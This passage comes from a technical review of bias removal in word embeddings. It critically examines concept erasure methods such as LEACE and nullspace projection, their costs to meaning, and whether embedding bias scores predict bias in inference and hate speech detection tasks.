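The guarantee is exact only for the vectors used to fit the method. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about image embeddings, but it applies to word embeddings too. This limitation could be serious for religion, because a few dozen labelled words are not enough to estimate how vectors vary in 300 dimensions.

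Equal group means over a whole vocabulary do not guarantee equal means within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that gender could remain recoverable among nurses even if it were not across all professions. A later proof by He and colleagues shows that when a group is associated with a task label, erasure cannot prevent linear recovery of the group both overall and within each label without also destroying the linear information about the task. The same limit applies to word embeddings if gender is associated with occupation.

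### Why non-linear classifiers still succeed

In the LEACE column of the example, squaring the second coordinate gives 4 for both female words and 1 for both male words. A classifier that can square its inputs therefore recovers every label, even though the two groups have the same mean. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a curved boundary separates two groups after LEACE. Iterative nullspace projection has the same weakness because it stops once linear classifiers can no longer predict the group.

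Even a linear rule can sometimes beat chance after LEACE. For example, a rule that labels every word above 1.5 as female gets three of the four words right. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses rather than accuracy.

Real word vectors can retain much of their gender information after projection. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied LEACE to GloVe vectors for male, female and neutral words. A neural network could still distinguish male from female words with 96.3% accuracy, and all three groups with 81.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. LEACE had removed only 2 of the 300 dimensions. After iterative nullspace projection, the male-female accuracy was lower, at 85.0%, probably because that method removes many more directions.

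Group information can remain in the vectors even when one classifier fails to find it. After iterative nullspace projection, the type of non-linear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance, but the neural network reached 85.0%. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) found that other non-linear classifiers recovered gender from GloVe with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. The paper's own non-linear method protected the vectors only against classifiers that used the same kernel, a function that determines which curved boundaries a classifier can draw.

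Linear operations can remove more group information than these methods do. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method is a projection that tries to match the groups' whole distributions instead of just their means. A version that first applied LEACE reduced the neural network's accuracy for male and female words to 51.8%, close to chance, by keeping only 125 of the 300 dimensions.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove a full guarantee under ideal conditions. The erased vector must be statistically independent of the group, and the original must be perfectly recoverable from the erased vector and the group label. Their proof also assumes that all other information is unrelated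 to the group, which is doubtful for words because gender and occupation are associated. Training may not achieve independence or perfect reconstruction either, so the guarantee does not show what a particular debiased embedding still contains.

### Evidence beyond gender

Most of these findings concern only gender, including Gonen and Goldberg's clusters and the tests of iterative nullspace projection and LEACE on GloVe. The theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues applies to any word pairs, but their experiments covered only gender.

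Beyond gender, Manzini and colleagues repeated the neighbour test for religion, and the Financial Conduct Authority repeated the classifier test for age, ethnicity and other characteristics. Both found that much of the original grouping remained. Zhang's thesis applied iterative nullspace projection to race in word embeddings.

The other tests for race used vectors of whole tweets. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment, a neural network identified whether a tweet was labelled as African-American English or Standard American English with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% after it. The test measured dialect, not associations with racial groups. It supports the view that LEACE leaves non-linear information, but it provides little evidence about stereotypes in a static embedding.

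Other categories will probably show similar results, because removing a few directions leaves most similarities between neutral words intact, whatever those directions represent. The results could be even harder to interpret for religion than for gender, because words such as "Ramadan", "halal" and "imam" are related in meaning, and a classifier that links them to Islam is not necessarily detecting a stereotype.

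## Costs to meaning and effects in applications

Projection weakens factual associations along with stereotypes when both lie along the same direction. Removing the direction that connects "violent" to "Muslim" also weakens the connection between "mosque" and "Muslim", and removing an age direction that connects "forgetful" to "old" also weakens the connection between "pension" and "old".

### How projection removes meaning

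Take these invented unit vectors:

| Word | Islam (+) or Christianity (−) | Religion in general | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Christian | −0.6 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| mosque | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| violent | 0.28 | 0 | 0.96 |

The first coordinate is the bias direction. Removing it changes the cosines as follows:

| | "Muslim", before | "Christian", before | Either word, after |
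|---|---|---|---|
| violent | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| mosque | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

"Violent" is now equally close to both groups, as intended. But "mosque" is also equally close to both, and "church", at (−0.6, 0.8, 0), would have the same vector as "mosque".

Projection weakens the factual association between "mosque" and "Muslim" more than the stereotype linking "violent" and "Muslim". It lowers the dot product of two words by the product of their components along the bias direction, which is 0.36 for the first pair and 0.17 for the second. Words that belong to a category by definition tend to have the largest components, so they tend to lose the most similarity. Hard debiasing can exempt "mosque", but "minaret", "Ramadan" and "halal" would also need to be exempted.

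Each further direction also shortens every vector that has a component along it. After the removal of perpendicular directions g₁ to gₖ, a unit vector w has the length

|w′| = √(1 − Σ (w·gᵢ)²)

Suppose "pension" and "old" have a cosine similarity of 0.40 before projection. Their components are 0.5 and 0.6 along an age direction, and 0.3 and −0.1 along a perpendicular direction for social class.

| Removed | Length of "pension" | Length of "old" | Cosine |
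|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Age | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Age and class | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Removing the age direction takes away most of the similarity between these two words. Removing the class direction then changes it again, although class isn't what connects them. With thousands of words and several directions, such side effects are hard to predict.

They may have contributed to the falling benchmark scores of Omrani and colleagues and to the incorrect analogies in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment.

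### How distortion grows with each component

In their June 2026 study of GloVe, word2vec and fastText, Kresin and colleagues removed gender components one at a time and measured the vectors at each step. The first component explained about 48% of the variance in the gender pairs, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. They take these figures as strong evidence that gender bias occupies few dimensions. The ten-component figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten components would explain all the variance in any list of ten pairs.

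Removing the first component nearly eliminated direct bias, but WEAT scores fell more slowly and irregularly, in a different pattern for each embedding, and sometimes rose again when another component was removed. The researchers attribute this to the associations being spread over many dimensions, which is plausible. Changes in the vectors' lengths could also contribute, as the cosine of "pension" and "old" illustrates.

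Removing each further component hardly reduced direct bias, but it moved the vectors further and tended to leave words with fewer of their original neighbours. The researchers plotted the measures on a normalised scale, which makes it hard to judge whether the distortion would matter to a user. They found no number of components that was best for every measure and embedding.

The study tests only gender. Religion would normally need at least two components, and the cost of removing the second is unknown.

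### Keeping meaning that correlates with gender

The words "bride" and "bridegroom" carry information about weddings as well as gender. In *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2022) criticise methods that remove whatever ordinary words share with gendered words, because this also removes the information about weddings. Their main example is half-sibling regression, which predicts each ordinary word's vector from those of the gendered words and subtracts the prediction. They propose using the differences between paired gendered words, such as "bride" and "bridegroom", instead.

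To compare the two choices, they took the 200 words most similar to each of "wedding", "service", "family" and "religion", and measured how strongly these words were still associated with that topic after debiasing. Using differences kept between 62% and 79% of the original association, and using whole words kept between 39% and 66%. This supports using differences, as projection methods already did in 2016, although even then the words lost at least a fifth of their association with the topic.

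The full method, DeSIP, tries to restore some of the loss. Its main version has three steps:

1. Remove from every vector its components along the differences of 11 pairs that carry little meaning besides gender, such as "he" and "she".
2. Predict each vector from other ordinary words, after subtracting from those words the influence of "proxies" such as "bride" and "bridegroom".
3. Add the prediction to the result of step 1.

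The idea is that gender may legitimately affect a word's meaning through ordinary words, but not through proxies. However, stereotypes also pass through ordinary words. If "nurse" is associated with women partly because "caring" is, step 3 could restore some of the stereotype. A second version, for users without a list of proxies, accepts the influence of nouns and adjectives that correlate with gender. These probably include stereotyped words, and Ding and colleagues admit that the selection is heuristic.

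They tested the methods on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The last two rows give the change in F-score for labelling parts of speech.

| Measure | Original | Hard debiasing | Half-sibling regression | DeSIP, with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster matching their former gender | 100% | 80.5% | 94.1% | 79.1% |
| Words classified by former gender | 99.8% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 85.5% |
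| WEAT, career and family | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.46 |
| WordSim | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.655 | 0.686 |
| SimLex | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.397 | 0.377 |
| Parts of speech, vectors swapped | | −0.078 | −0.067 | −0.013 |
| Parts of speech, model retrained | | −0.019 | −0.006 | −0.002 |

DeSIP did much less damage to the existing tagging model than the other two methods, and left slightly less gender information behind. Retraining the model removed most of the difference, so the advantage matters mainly when the vectors in existing software are replaced without retraining.

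The rise in WordSim above its original value suggests that DeSIP changes more than gender. Step 3 adds a prediction of the whole vector, not just the part that step 1 removed, so it may count some ordinary meaning twice. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that restoring information this way needs a more rigorous justification. They tested only gender. They say the method extends easily to race or class, but someone would first have to decide which words are proxies for those categories.

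### Inferences about gender, nationality and religion

Changing the vectors matters to users only if it changes what a program does. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They later used the same task to test OSCaR. "The accountant ate a bagel" doesn't specify the accountant's gender, so the right label for "The man ate a bagel" is neutral. A biased model may label the second sentence as following from the first.

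They generated over two million such pairs from 164 occupations, three pairs of gendered words, and lists of verbs and objects. For nationality and religion, they replaced occupations with words of praise or blame, as in "The evil person crashed a car" and "The French person crashed a car". The correct answer for every pair was neutral. One model using GloVe vectors gave a 97% probability that a Muslim person had swapped a cap if a dishonest person had.

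For gender, they removed the direction from "he" to "she". For nationality they used the first principal component of eight words such as "american" and "korean", and for religion the first two components of eight words for believers. They projected every word and retrained the model:

| Category removed | Neutral answers, before | Neutral answers, after | Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
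| None | | | 86.98% |
| Gender | 39.4% | 51.9% | 87.20% |
| Nationality | 76.0% | 88.7% | 86.87% |
| Religion | 76.5% | 89.4% | 87.18% |

The improvement for nationality and religion is some of the best evidence that projection can help an application for categories other than gender. The words used to find the nationality and religion subspaces did not appear in the test sentences, so the improvement is not simply due to reusing a word list. Removing random directions instead of gender gave only 40.5% neutral answers, which rules out the possibility that any change to the vectors would work as well. The researchers report no such control for nationality or religion.

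The averages hide some strong stereotypes. Before projection, the model gave an average probability of 99.3% that a sentence about an Iraqi person followed from one about a rude person, and after projection it still gave 62.9%. The religion list may also be too narrow, because five of its eight words are "christian" or the name of a Christian denomination or tradition, and none refers to Jews.

The model may have lost knowledge about the groups even though its accuracy did not change, because ordinary test sentences seldom depend on such knowledge. In the later OSCaR experiments, projection made models worse at inferences that depend on gender. A fair test for religion would include sentence pairs such as "The imam arrived" and "A Muslim arrived".

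The benefits did not extend reliably to context-dependent models. ELMo, an early example, has a first layer with one vector per word and two later layers that take the sentence into account. Removing gender from the first layer raised the share of neutral answers from 39.1% to 50.2%, but removing it from all three layers worked hardly better than removing random directions. For nationality and religion, even projection on the first layer reduced neutrality. The share of pairs to which the model gave a neutral probability above 0.7 fell from 59.7% to 48.4% for nationality and from 52.4% to 39.1% for religion. Dev and colleagues suggest that the later layers may bring the bias back from context.

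### Hate speech and marginalised authors

A hate speech detector can harm a group by flagging its members' harmless posts, which amounts to censorship, or by missing abuse aimed at them. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, call these author bias and target bias. They applied hard and soft debiasing for gender and race to word2vec, fastText and GloVe, then trained a neural network on each set of vectors, keeping the vectors fixed.

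The test for author bias used 83,077 tweets labelled with the author's gender and race. The detectors showed little of this bias before debiasing. None wrongly flagged non-white authors more often than white ones, and only the GloVe detector wrongly flagged women more often than men, by an insignificant amount.

The next table shows how debiasing changed false alarms for women relative to men, and for non-white authors relative to white authors. The values appear to be changes in log-odds, so a positive number means relatively more false alarms for the marginalised group.

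| Embedding | Women, hard | Women, soft | Non-white authors, hard | Non-white authors, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | +0.13 | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| fastText | +0.05 | +0.25 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| GloVe | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

In Sun and colleagues' figures, hard debiasing increased false alarms for women in two embeddings and made no difference in the third, although they write that it reduced them. Even the largest increase, for women after soft debiasing of fastText, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The safest reading is that debiasing had no measurable effect for marginalised authors. The label "non-white" also combines several groups, so the experiment could have missed an effect on Black authors.

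The test for target bias used 44,671 posts, many of them offensive only by implication. With word2vec, both debiasing methods made the detector miss more offensive posts about women, relative to posts about men (p = 0.041 for hard debiasing and 0.042 for soft). None of the other 16 changes in the missed-post rates for women, Black people and Asian people was significant. With 18 comparisons, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the two results are only suggestive. The tests for race had little power because only 660 posts in the collection targeted white people, the reference group.

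Loss of meaning may explain the extra missed posts about women. Someone who jokes about women's driving relies on the reader to recognise a stereotype, and a detector can't recognise it if the vectors no longer contain it. Sun and colleagues note that debiasing removes contextual information, and that detectors using vectors with better scores for stereotype or sentiment tended to label fewer posts as hateful. They connect the missed posts to their finding that soft debiasing strengthened stereotyped gender analogies in word2vec. But hard debiasing slightly weakened those analogies and had almost the same effect on missed posts, so the analogies are unlikely to be the cause.

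Debiasing also helped in some cases. With word2vec, the estimated probability that "Well that's ok-you're a girl" was offensive rose from 0.16 to 0.69 after soft debiasing. Such examples are not typical, because the researchers chose them from the posts that moved furthest toward "offensive". Overall accuracy changed little. F-scores on the implicitly offensive posts fell by at most 0.023, and those on the tweets with known authors stayed within about 0.013 of their original values.

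### DeepSoftDebias

Soft debiasing multiplies every vector by one matrix, which limits it to linear changes. *From Prejudice to Parity* (Rakshit, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called DeepSoftDebias, which replaces the matrix with a neural network that takes a word vector and returns a new one of the same size. As in soft debiasing, training balances preserving similarities between words against reducing bias. Larger vectors needed deeper networks, with one block of layers for vectors of up to 1,024 dimensions and three for those of about 4,450.

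The researchers applied the projection to vectors from language models such as BERT, Llama 3 and Mamba rather than to GloVe or word2vec. They passed each word of a Reddit vocabulary through a model to get one vector per word. This produces a fixed table, as GloVe and word2vec do, but debiasing the table does not change how the language model writes or makes decisions.

In BERT, DeepSoftDebias raised MAC from 0.343 to 0.917 for gender, from 0.440 to 0.997 for race and from 0.455 to 0.971 for religion. Ordinary soft debiasing raised it to between 0.734 and 0.798. These gains are hard to interpret as reductions in bias. In RoBERTa, the original MAC was 0.025 for every category, so group words and stereotypes had an average cosine of 0.975. Almost all of RoBERTa's word vectors probably pointed the same way, so any method that spread them out would raise MAC.

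The first term of the algorithm as printed pushes the products of the network's outputs toward the identity matrix, without comparing them with the original vectors. If the code works this way, it spreads the vectors out instead of preserving their relationships.

On two benchmarks of stereotyped sentences, where 50 is neutral, DeepSoftDebias scored between 49.8 and 52.6 for gender, race and religion. The researchers selected these scores from different language models, such as Mamba for gender and Llama 3 for race on one benchmark. They also had to adapt at least one of the benchmarks to work with averages of word vectors. Vectors with no meaning would also be expected to score about 50, so these scores alone are not evidence that the debiased vectors kept their meaning.

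On tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, average F-scores for inference rose by 0.017 after debiasing for gender and by 0.027 for religion, and did not change for race. Average F-scores for recognising paraphrases rose after debiasing for gender and race but fell by 0.037 for religion. The vectors clearly kept useful information. But GLUE does not measure fairness, so Rakshit and colleagues leave open whether an application using the debiased vectors would treat groups more equally.

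### Embedding scores and bias in applications

Most papers on debiasing assume that a better WEAT or MAC score leads to a fairer application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found no earlier research confirming this, and trained hundreds of models to check. They both reduced and increased the bias in word2vec and fastText embeddings to get a wide range of WEAT scores. They did this by removing stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, and by moving chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart.

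They then measured bias in two applications, coreference resolution and hate speech detection. Coreference resolution means working out who a pronoun refers to, and a biased system does better when "he" refers to a physician and "she" to a secretary than the other way round. For hate speech detection, in English and Spanish, they compared performance on posts about women, men and migrants.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no relationship between WEAT scores and application bias that held across all their tests. In coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings but none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, when the researchers had moved the vectors, lower WEAT scores went with a smaller gap between groups in the share of hateful posts found, but when they had edited the training text, lower scores went with a larger gap. In Spanish, there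 was no consistent positive relationship for gender or for migrants. The researchers therefore advise against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

They did not test projection, because it hardly changes which words are neighbours and they expected it to improve WEAT scores without affecting applications. That prediction is reasonable, but the inference experiments on GloVe suggest that it is too pessimistic for some tasks.

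Their WEAT lists also covered different stereotypes from those in the applications. A test of whether embeddings associate maths words with men may reveal little about bias involving physicians and secretaries. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the English experiments with words taken from the application data. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and application bias across both kinds of embedding and several performance measures.

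| Application bias | WEAT with the application's words | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender of the target | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, white or African-American English | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The two columns contrast sharply for coreference, but they differ in more than the choice of words for WEAT. Katô and Miyao also used the matching lists to increase or reduce the bias. In the left column they moved the occupations that appear in the application, while in the right column they mostly moved other words. The result still supports debiasing and measuring the words that matter to the application. Even then, a WEAT score of zero does not guarantee unbiased results, since vectors with that score still gave an F-score gap of about 0.1 in coreference.

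Matching the words hardly helped with hate speech detection. A coreference system chooses between two occupations, so their distances from "he" and "she" directly affect its answer. A hate speech detector classifies a whole post, which can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

The 2025 study's results for hate speech are somewhat more favourable. Sun and colleagues found that better embedding scores were associated with fewer missed posts about marginalised groups, relative to the reference groups. MAC and an analogy score predicted this for Asian and Black targets, and a sentiment score predicted it for women. None of the scores predicted author bias. But the study used only nine sets of vectors for each category, from three embeddings in their original form and after each kind of debiasing. If the analysis treated thousands of posts that share the same vectors as independent evidence,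 it overstated the statistical significance.

The difference between targets and authors makes sense, however, and Katô and Miyao's results agree with it to some extent. Their highest correlation for hate speech, 0.33, was for the target's gender, and they found no clear relationship for dialect. Posts about women usually contain words for women, and an embedding score can measure the positions of those words. Posts by Black authors need not mention race, and a detector may react instead to dialect words that appear in neither the defining sets nor the test. There is no particular reason to expect projection along a direction from "brad" to "jamal" to correct that.

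Research on language models has not settled the matter either. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a correlation between the two kinds of gender bias vanished when they were measured on different datasets. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for both and found that bias in a pretrained model can carry over to its tasks. Abdullah X's *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026) tested eight models on matched applicants with different Chilean surnames. Seven associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than common ones, but most gave the matched applicants almost identical scores. The correlation between association and unequal treatment was only 0.20, though with eight models the estimate is very imprecise.
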